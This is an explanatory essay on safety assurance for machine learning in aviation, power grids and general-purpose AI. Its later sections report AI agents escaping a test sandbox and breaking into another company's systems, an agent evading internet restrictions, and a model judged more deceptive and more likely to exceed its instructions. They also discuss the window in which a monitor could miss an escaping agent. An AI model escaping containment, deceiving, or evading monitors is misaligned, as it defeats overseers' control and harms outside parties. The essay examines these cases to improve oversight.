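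The regulators largely accept the objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's refusal of levels A and B to limited experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance methods. EASA intends to reconsider as experience and methods improve. Until then, a developer can't get a lower level for a network just by making it one part of a larger system.

Years of safe service at level C would help show whether learning assurance works, but could not by themselves justify level A. Regulators would still need another reason to trust the network, such as a proof of the right property or a way to explain its behaviour as a whole.

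The statistical argument can also fail below the cap, because a detector's level depends on what the pilot does. Suppose a pilot on her own misses 40 percent of nearby aircraft and the detector misses 5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 2 percent. If she comes to trust the detector and rarely looks out, she might miss 90 percent, and both would miss 4.5 percent, still far less than she misses without the detector. But at dusk, outside its operational design domain, the detector might miss half of all aircraft. Both would then miss 45 percent, more than an attentive pilot misses alone in daylight.

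EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Boeing's assessment of MCAS also relied on pilots responding the way its engineers assumed they would. The detector's developers would therefore have to study how pilots behave after months of using it, because test images can't show this.

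## What do grid operators let machine learning do?

Grid operators mostly use machine learning to inform people and seldom to operate equipment. A learned model may forecast tomorrow's demand, but a person or a conventional program usually decides whether to operate a circuit breaker. EASA set such a limit for aircraft, but no regulator set this one for the grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, states that there is no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector. Grid companies have had to decide for themselves, and they have generally given models less freedom where a mistake could do more harm.

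### Forecasting

ERCOT manages about 90 percent of Texas's electricity demand, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools it already uses. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. Each averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

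Averaging works well when the models make different mistakes. If one model's forecast is 300 megawatt-hours too high and another's is 300 too low, their average is right. But if all the models were trained on data from years without a severe ice storm, they may all be too high when one arrives. Demand from data centres is also hard to forecast because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, it depends on how much computing the centres do, not on the weather or the time of day.

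People have time to notice a wrong forecast because it doesn't switch anything by itself. If the tool predicts that the batteries can supply 2,000 MW for two hours, but they hold enough for only one, operators can see them draining faster than expected and start reserve generators. This costs money, and on a day with few reserves, operators could still have to cut off customers.

ERCOT is also developing a tool that looks for unusual electricity prices, most of which come from wrong data entering the program that sets generators' output. ERCOT currently searches for these prices with fixed rules, which takes staff a lot of time, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A false alarm from the new tool would waste an afternoon of an analyst's time.

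### Choosing what to simulate

Contingency analysis under the N-1 criterion needs one simulation per component, which a computer can manage. But a grid with 5,000 components has about 12.5 million pairs that could fail together, and simulating them all at a tenth of a second each would take one processor two weeks. A trained network could rank the pairs quickly, and the simulator could then check the 10,000 it ranked worst in 17 minutes.

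A physical simulation run after a learned filter protects against only one of the filter's two kinds of mistake. The simulator would correct the network's false alarms by showing that those pairs were harmless, but it would miss a dangerous pair that the network ranked 10,001st, because it would never check that pair.

ERCOT lists a related possibility, that machine learning might let it study more cases in real time when it calculates the cheapest secure way to run the grid. ERCOT has to limit the number of cases because the calculation is so slow.

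Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central United States, has gone further with planning studies. Before a new power station can connect, engineers must simulate its effect on the network, and this study takes 18 to 27 months. The operator is working with Hitachi and NVIDIA on a tool that it thinks could cut the time by up to 80 percent, to about four or five months. Stewart and colleagues report that the operator expected to begin pilots in the winter of 2025–2026. Applicants will still be able to choose a conventional study, so engineers can compare the results.

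A network can also propose an action for a physics-based program to check. This is safer than using the network as a filter, because no action reaches the grid unchecked. It is also easier than proving in advance that a power-flow network always respects the limits, since the program only has to check one proposal for the grid's present state.

### Advising the control room

California's grid operator, CAISO, is testing an assistant called Genie. CAISO's staff have to read large numbers of reports about out-of-service equipment, many in free text and often under time pressure. Genie combines a language model with other learned models and fixed rules. It picks out the important terms, links each report to data about the grid and the weather, and answers questions in ordinary language, but a human operator still makes the decision.

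The operator provides less protection if she doesn't read the original reports. Suppose Genie's summary leaves out that one of three lines into a town is already down for repairs. An operator who relies on the summary might approve maintenance on a second line and leave the town with only one. She could prevent this by reading all the reports herself, but the tool is supposed to save her that work.

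Stewart and colleagues repeat a NERC report's warning that people often wrongly assume an AI system reasons as they do. They also cite a RAND study which found that operators with AI assistance and operators without it may make incompatible decisions. Neighbouring control rooms could have this problem even if every assistant worked as intended.

Stewart and colleagues recommend testing a model's advice by running it in "shadow mode" for some months. The model makes recommendations, people make decisions without depending on them, and engineers compare the two. The utility might then let the model act automatically for specific functions once, for example, 99 percent of its recommendations have proved correct. Such a threshold is a weak test for emergencies, because if one recommendation in 1,000 concerns an emergency, a model could get every emergency wrong and still be right 99.9 percent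 of the time.

PJM, which runs the largest American grid by demand, reported on its own experiments and concluded that AI has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight" (PJM, 2024).

### Acting on equipment

Entergy Louisiana comes closest to letting a model act. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them first. It can also reroute power and isolate a damaged section automatically. Stewart and colleagues relay a report that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption.

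These figures come from a trade publication, and nobody can directly observe an avoided outage. The description also doesn't separate the learned prediction from the automatic switching, which utilities can do with conventional software. Still, Entergy chose a sensible place to start, because a mistake on a distribution network affects far fewer people than a mistake on the transmission network.

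Protective relays are a harder case because they act within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve the decision. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the IEEE's committee on relays (PSRC), lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. Overcurrent relays may miss such faults, for example when a broken wire lies on dry soil. If the network can only add trips, the drawback is some loss of relay security, meaning more unnecessary trips.

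### Competitions to run a simulated grid

Researchers have tested much more ambitious control in simulation. The "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which began in 2019, asked teams to write programs, called agents, that keep a grid running without a human operator. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first task, in which an agent had to run the grid for several simulated days, acting every five minutes. The organisers judged the finalists on ten scenarios the teams had not seen.

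The agents mainly worked by changing the grid's topology, the way lines connect at substations. Suppose two lines bring 700 MW into a substation, and each can carry 400 MW. If the second line has twice the impedance of the first, the first carries 467 MW and is overloaded, while the second carries 233 MW. The agent can split the substation so that each line supplies half the demand, 350 MW. This removes the overload without starting a power station or cutting anyone off. But each half then depends on a single line, so the split may cause a blackout later.

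The 2019 grid had 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. In 2020 the organisers moved to one with 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), which describes a later edition of the contest. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a retrospective on the 2020 contest, reports that teams from Baidu and Huawei did very well despite having little experience of power systems. It also found that agents became more robust when they trained against a program that attacks the grid by disconnecting lines.

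The 2021 edition gives the clearest picture of how agents fail. It also scored them on warning a human operator at the right moment, before they lost control. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 scenarios. Each therefore failed in eight. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared about

8 × 8 / 24 ≈ 2.7

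of them. They shared seven. An operator who had both agents, and somehow always knew which one to follow, would have prevented a blackout in only one more scenario than with either alone. The likely reason is the one Littlewood and Strigini gave for separately written programs, that some situations are hard for everyone.

The best designs rarely relied on learning alone. If a substation has six connections, and each can go to either of two busbars (the metal bars that join lines together), it has 32 possible arrangements. Fourteen such substations have about 10²¹ combined arrangements, so a program can't simulate them all. A trained neural network can quickly pick a few promising ones, but some of its choices may overload a line. A simulator can then check these and reject the bad ones. A fixed rule can also help, such as leaving the grid alone while every line is well within its limits.

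The 2019 winner started by imitating good decisions and then learned by trial and error. Later agents extended this into a curriculum, in which a slow search finds useful actions, a network learns to copy them, and further training improves on them. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes a shift from agents that relied on learning alone to such curricula and to tree search, in which a program simulates several possible sequences of actions before choosing one. The paper's own agent is based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a network with tree search. The experiments used 1,004 four-week scenarios and kept a tenth of them for testing.

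That agent ran on the same 14-substation grid used in 2019, which has five generators, while ERCOT manages about 1,250. The simulator that checks an agent's plans in these contests describes the test grid almost perfectly, but a real operator's model may be wrong about how equipment will behave, as it was in Spain in 2025. Stewart and colleagues estimate the combined inaccuracy of simulated training data at around 10 percent.

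### Ranking the damage

Stewart and colleagues also tried to rank uses of AI by the harm that a corrupted model could do. For each use, they considered ten kinds of attack, such as feeding a model false measurements or tampering with its training data. They then judged the effects on safety, equipment, cost, and the size and length of an outage. They separately assessed what would happen if a utility did without AI.

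| Use | Harm if someone corrupts the model | Harm from not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Detecting and locating faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

The case for AI is weakest in autonomous control because, for example, false frequency data could make a model disconnect a part of the grid that was working normally. This is the only one of the three uses where a corrupted model would clearly do more harm than having no model. The case for using AI to find faults is much stronger.

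These expert judgements rank events by how bad they would be, not how likely they are. The events start with deliberate attacks, though an honest mistake could have the same effect on the grid.

The report recommends that every system have a manual override, and that control return to people or to conservative rules if a model's output is out of bounds or its confidence is low. A separate "watchdog" should monitor the model's input data and processing time. This is close to the runtime guards engineers have built for aircraft. Relying on the model's own confidence is the weak part, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

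Stewart and colleagues also suggest using simple rules to catch recommendations that would break a limit, then relaxing these checks as trust grows. Relaxing them seems unwise for dangerous actions. If a model has run for a year with a checker, the good record is that of the model and checker combined, and the checker may have prevented the failures that would have reduced people's trust.

Security agencies give similar advice. The American agency CISA and partners in six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) about using AI in computers that control physical equipment. They advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a use justifies them, set up governance and continuous testing, and keep human oversight and plans for failure. The dangers they name include models that drift, or gradually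 stop matching the equipment, and AI that bypasses a safety process.

### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. According to the Act's preamble, such a component directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. A neural network that trips a line when it detects a broken wire would probably qualify. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably wouldn't, although a bad forecast can also contribute to a blackout.

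The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be adequately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. For systems used in electricity supply, the maker can generally assess its own compliance. The Act sets no failure rate like aviation's 10⁻⁹, so much will depend on the technical standards that fill in the details.

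These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European grid companies that want to use a safety component based on machine learning have to rely on existing electricity and product-safety law and on their own judgement.

### Is the caution about the models or the companies?

Some of the delay comes from the companies. ERCOT reports that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent and spread across departments, and that few of its staff are ready to develop machine learning tools. Security rules for critical infrastructure also restrict its use of cloud computing, where other industries train their models. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller American utilities, which face lighter regulation, have moved to cloud services faster than large ones, and they expect the same with AI. If they are right, rules and purchasing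 habits affect how quickly utilities adopt the same technology.

Scarce data is a more fundamental obstacle. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a utility with records of only a dozen transformer failures. Suppose it trains a model on eight and tests it on the other four. Even if the model predicts all four, the utility can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the model would predict at least 47 percent of such failures, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

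Scarce data is a problem mainly because machine learning models learn from examples. Contingency analysis relies on physical laws instead, so it also works for a line that has never tripped. Simulated examples can fill some gaps, but they leave out events that nobody thought to simulate.

ERCOT says the difficulty of explaining machine-learning models has slowed their adoption, especially where reliability is crucial. But ERCOT already forecasts with a neural network that is just as hard to explain, so this difficulty can't be the only reason. Operators accept a model they can't explain when they can check its output or have time to recover from a mistake.

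The competitions help to separate these causes, because the teams could generate as much data as their computers allowed and did not have to go through procurement. The two best agents in 2021 still failed to keep the grid running in a third of the scenarios. The organisers had made the task difficult, and human operators might have failed in some of those scenarios too. Even so, the result suggests that better data and faster procurement would bring more forecasting and advisory tools into control rooms but would not be enough to justify letting a learned model run the grid alone.

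## Do the methods carry over to general-purpose AI models?

ERCOT can estimate how much harm a wrong battery forecast would do because it knows what the forecast is for. The developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know what the model will be used for. The same model may correct one person's essay and summarise another's medical records. As an agent, which runs programs and uses websites to complete a task, it may work on a company's software for hours without supervision. Other firms use the model to build products its developer never sees.

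The traffic detector could have an operational design domain of daylight, good visibility and limited closing speeds. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, so its developer can't list every hazard. Some harm comes from misuse, such as when someone asks for help with a computer attack or a chemical weapon. The model may also do harm that nobody asked for while carrying out an innocent task.

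The number of requests makes this worse. If a model answers a billion requests a day and gives dangerous advice once in ten million, it gives dangerous advice a hundred times a day. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose tool faces more demands than any one application built on it. They think it should therefore perhaps have stronger assurance, although assuring it seems harder.

### Eight steps without a known use

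Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps. Their analysis suggests the following comparison:

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, crew | Unknown until someone builds an application |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the selected altitude | Almost anything a user asks |
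| 3. Find the hazards | The nose drops without a command | Different for each use |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Only very general rules |
| 5. Check that they deal with every hazard | Expert review, repeated as the design changes | Not possible without the hazards |
| 6. Specify how the system works | A written design | No readable design |
| 7. Verify the product | Reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests |
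| 8. Argue that all this is enough | An assurance case | An argument that inherits the earlier gaps |

Machine learning of any kind disrupts steps 6 and 7. General-purpose models also have no fixed use, which disrupts steps 1 to 5. This is a serious loss because engineers have made their worst mistakes in these early steps, even when they knew exactly what they were building. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of step 7, and they trace the failures to step 5, as with MCAS.

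The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the hazards depend on what the software does in a particular aircraft. By the same reasoning, a regulator could approve a hospital's record-summarising system but not the language model inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that model developers work through all the steps for a range of representative applications, which would at least show whether their assurance techniques are adequate for those applications.

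Another way to deal with endless possibilities, used by nuclear engineers, is to design for a few worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami. This works because a wall that stops the largest wave also stops the smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could list enough such cases for AI, where events differ in so many ways. For example, a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent may still help with fraud.

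### The sandbox that everyone relied on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run programs but should not be able to reach anything outside.

If the sandbox holds, the agents can try anything without harming outsiders. It therefore acts as a runtime guard, and needs a level of assurance that matches the worst thing the agents could do outside it. OpenAI's response suggests that it had less. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company afterwards tightened network restrictions, reduced standing access privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The test had taken isolation for granted, but an engineer who had written "the agents get out" in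 a hazard assessment could have asked for these changes beforehand.

A sandbox is conventional software, so engineers can specify, trace and test it even if they understand little about the agent inside. The incident is therefore a poor argument against using dependability methods on AI, because those methods suit the part that failed. But engineers can't assume, as is the habit in aviation, that faults occur at random like flipped bits, because a capable agent may search for the one weakness in the sandbox.

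OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes so that engineers can find weaknesses first. In September, despite earlier repairs, an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi.

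### Asking how control could fail

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson, suits this kind of problem. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they then ask how it could lead to a loss. Suppose the action is to pause an agent:

| How the action could go wrong | Example |
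|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The monitor doesn't recognise a new kind of break-in |
| Someone takes it at a harmful moment | The agent is halfway through changing a live database |
| It comes too late | The agent has already copied a password |
| It ends too soon | Staff restart the agent before they close the gap |

The third row applies directly to OpenAI's new monitoring. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system identifies a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. An analyst would ask what it could do in that time, and can ask this without understanding the model's weights.

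There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied it to two learned systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice. In both, the analysts found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions use the system. A hazard of this type might be a doctor refusing a patient painkillers because of a high risk score, without looking at the reasons for it.

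But each of these systems had a specific function, so the analysts knew which people to put in the diagram. For a general-purpose model, the diagram changes with every application. A developer could still analyse its own training and testing, where it knows who controls what.

Probabilistic risk assessment goes further and estimates how often each chain of events will happen. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one run out of 1,000, the sandbox fails in one attempt out of 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 10. The chance of an undetected escape is then

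0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million runs. Each number after the first must allow for what has already happened, however. An agent clever enough to get out may also be clever enough to avoid the monitor. If it always is, the last factor becomes 1 and the result is ten times worse. The first factor may also change with every new model. The calculation shows engineers which barrier matters most, but they would be unwise to put much trust in the one in a million.

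### An argument that a model is honest

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed such arguments for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024) and sorted them into four categories. The simplest is that the model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe.

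An argument that a system can't cause a particular harm can be very strong. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two ways of arguing that a civil nuclear reactor won't explode like a bomb. One is to calculate that the necessary arrangement of fuel is very unlikely. The better one is to show that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. But if an AI model can't cause a harm, the next version may be able to. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. A developer in that position has to argue that the model won't do great harm even if it can.

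*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) attempts this. ("Alignment" means that a system's behaviour matches what people intend.) In a debate, one AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a judge picks the winner. If training rewards the winner, and lies are easier to expose than to defend, the system should learn to be honest. The argument for safety rests on four claims:

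1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Suppose the agent does research for an AI company and could falsify its results. The company can test the first claim by watching debates. For the third, the sketch relies on continuing to train the agent during use. Whether the fourth holds depends on the kind of work the agent does. One false result in 1,000 may do little damage if people repeat the important experiments, but the same error rate could be disastrous if a single wrong action can't be undone.

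The second claim looks weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby want an accepted theory to connect what an engineer has measured to the useful conclusion she draws from it, as the theory of test coverage does for ordinary code. To infer that an agent is honest because it wins debates, developers would need to know that training had explored enough alternative strategies and that the judge could not be fooled. An agent might win with a false argument whose flaw takes the opponent too long to find. The sketch treats these gaps as open research problems and says the argument could be compelling if researchers solved them.

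The reasoning that connects the claims needs work too. If "mostly honest" means honest 99 percent of the time and the setting allows only one lie in 1,000, the second and fourth claims may both sound true while the conclusion is false. Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter kind of assurance case is meant to prevent this by requiring that the lower claims together entail the one above them.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

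On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

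*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, explains how the process should work. A team writes documents covering the model's training, sandbox and monitoring. Someone outside that team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

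The dissenting report is the most promising part. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance and recommend that someone argue the opposite case. Aviation's independence objectives exist for a similar reason. But the leaders who hold the vetoes all work for a company that wants the run to continue.

The FAA also delegates checks to engineers inside the aviation industry, because they know the product best. Bloomfield and Rushby think MCAS exposed the weakness of this arrangement, but they say regulators have reinforced it and it has otherwise worked well. The FAA can still refuse to approve the aircraft. OpenAI's documents go to an internal oversight committee, and auditors get enough access to check them, but the guidelines themselves give no government agency a veto.

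A safety case can also go out of date. According to Zietsman, DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools, withdraws a tool's approval when engineers move it to a new environment, unless they show that the change makes no difference. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run when someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case. This requirement is weaker than the aviation rule because someone has to find the problem first.

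### What developers report when something goes wrong

Airlines must report events like the JetBlue A320's sudden drop, which can lead to an outside investigation and an airworthiness directive. AI developers have begun to accept some similar duties. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. In its September guidelines, OpenAI goes further in one respect by promising to publish the findings of investigations into serious cases of misaligned behaviour, along with the changes that follow. It also promises to tell affected third parties as soon as possible. These are one company's commitments, and it can revise them.

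The rules also suit released products better than internal experiments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles severe risks under Californian and EU law. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get round human oversight. Yet the Hugging Face incident began in a test inside the company. An aircraft on a test flight can also crash into a house, and its manufacturer would be expected to report the crash even if the aircraft had never carried airline passengers.

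Finding the cause is also harder, because investigators can't look for faulty logic in a program, as they did after the Qantas accident. OpenAI's guidelines instead call for experiments in which researchers remove a suspected part of the training to see whether the behaviour goes away, or run the same situation many times to count how often it returns. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 30 of 1,000 repetitions, and in only 2 after researchers remove one set of training tasks. They have probably found a cause, but not all of it, because the behaviour still occurs.

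### Where assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance could fail by addressing the wrong risks, by using techniques too weak for the right ones, or by not communicating its claims to the public. On the first point, they criticise the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on malicious users and extreme harm. Even without malicious users, a mediocre model can do damage if millions of people rely on it, for example by spreading poor information or replacing better human work.

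Their second warning is about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It is a good way to find problems, but Bloomfield and Rushby say it gives very low confidence that none remain. They object to its use as the main check on whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. For software at aviation's level A, assurance typically costs more than development. They think AI developers haven't appreciated that a much greater risk requires different methods, not just more of the same testing.

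In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby also found that no company or government framework they examined mentioned guards or other protection outside the model. Even guaranteed safe AI, which they treat as an exception, covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. This criticism is now partly out of date, because OpenAI uses several layers of protection and monitors most deployments. But some of its monitors read the model's internal activity and others are automated investigators, so both kinds may share the model's blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby would give more credit to an independent check outside the model.

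Since they don't believe anyone can currently prevent faults in general-purpose models, they want to rely more on resilience. In aviation, recovery after an unsafe failure is the last resort, but they would make early detection and recovery a major strategy for general-purpose models and extend it to society. For example, if a model might help someone make a poison, governments can restrict the ingredients and stock an antidote. These measures work whichever model the poisoner uses.

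OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale example of resilience. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company withdrew access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole action sequences, and then restored limited access.

How far such repairs can go depends on the number of rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman:

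| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each causes a failure once in | 100 million demands | 100 billion demands |
| Serious failures overall | 1 per million demands | 1 per million demands |
| Faults seen after a billion demands | practically all | about 1% |

After a billion demands, Model A's developer can repair nearly every fault. Model B's developer can repair the 1,000 or so faults that have appeared, but the model will still fail 99 percent as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that language models are more like B, and that their minor failures become less common while serious ones hardly decline.

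They also exclude harm that is irreversible or too severe to accept even once, because nobody can undo the leak of a secret and a society can't learn from its own extinction. For these risks, resilience can help only by detecting near misses early enough for people to stop developing or releasing a model. They therefore want decision-makers to ask, before any release, how much harm a wrong decision could cause before anyone noticed the mistake.

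### Discipline or false precision?

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models, thinks AI companies need much more of this discipline. After leaving OpenAI, he argued that they should plan as carefully as nuclear power plants and busy airports do, with enough redundancy that one human error can't cause a disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He knew OpenAI's practices from the inside, but this is one person's account.

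The escapes from sandboxes support his view, because asking ordinary questions about failure could have exposed the reliance on isolation. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that checks can change what a company does. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Those results were enough to justify holding it back, even without a failure rate.

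Sceptics can reply that a formal safety case makes a system look better understood than it is. OpenAI's own proposal for capability thresholds gives them an example. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a threshold, and wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text:

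perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better. The number is exact, but it isn't a measure of danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies can hardly compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's values either, because they come from its internal code.

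This is a good objection to the number but a weaker one to safety cases. Aviation engineers face the same temptation, and DO-178C partly guards against it by forbidding them to turn a software level into a failure rate. A safety case can state that nobody knows how often a sandbox will fail, so the run must not depend on the sandbox alone. It becomes misleading when its writers hide such doubts.

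There is more concrete evidence for the other complaint, that these methods slow useful work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to research, and an estimated 20 percent more computing for the model activity that the new system monitors. Some safety research probably waited too, since OpenAI had to give it priority when moving work to the secured environments. Failures in the long-task model also appeared only when people used it, so a rule against using any model until its safety case was complete would have delayed their discovery.

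These figures show what the precautions cost OpenAI, but not what they prevented. The company says it bears the cost without knowing whether its competitors are as careful, so it wants common standards. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce them.
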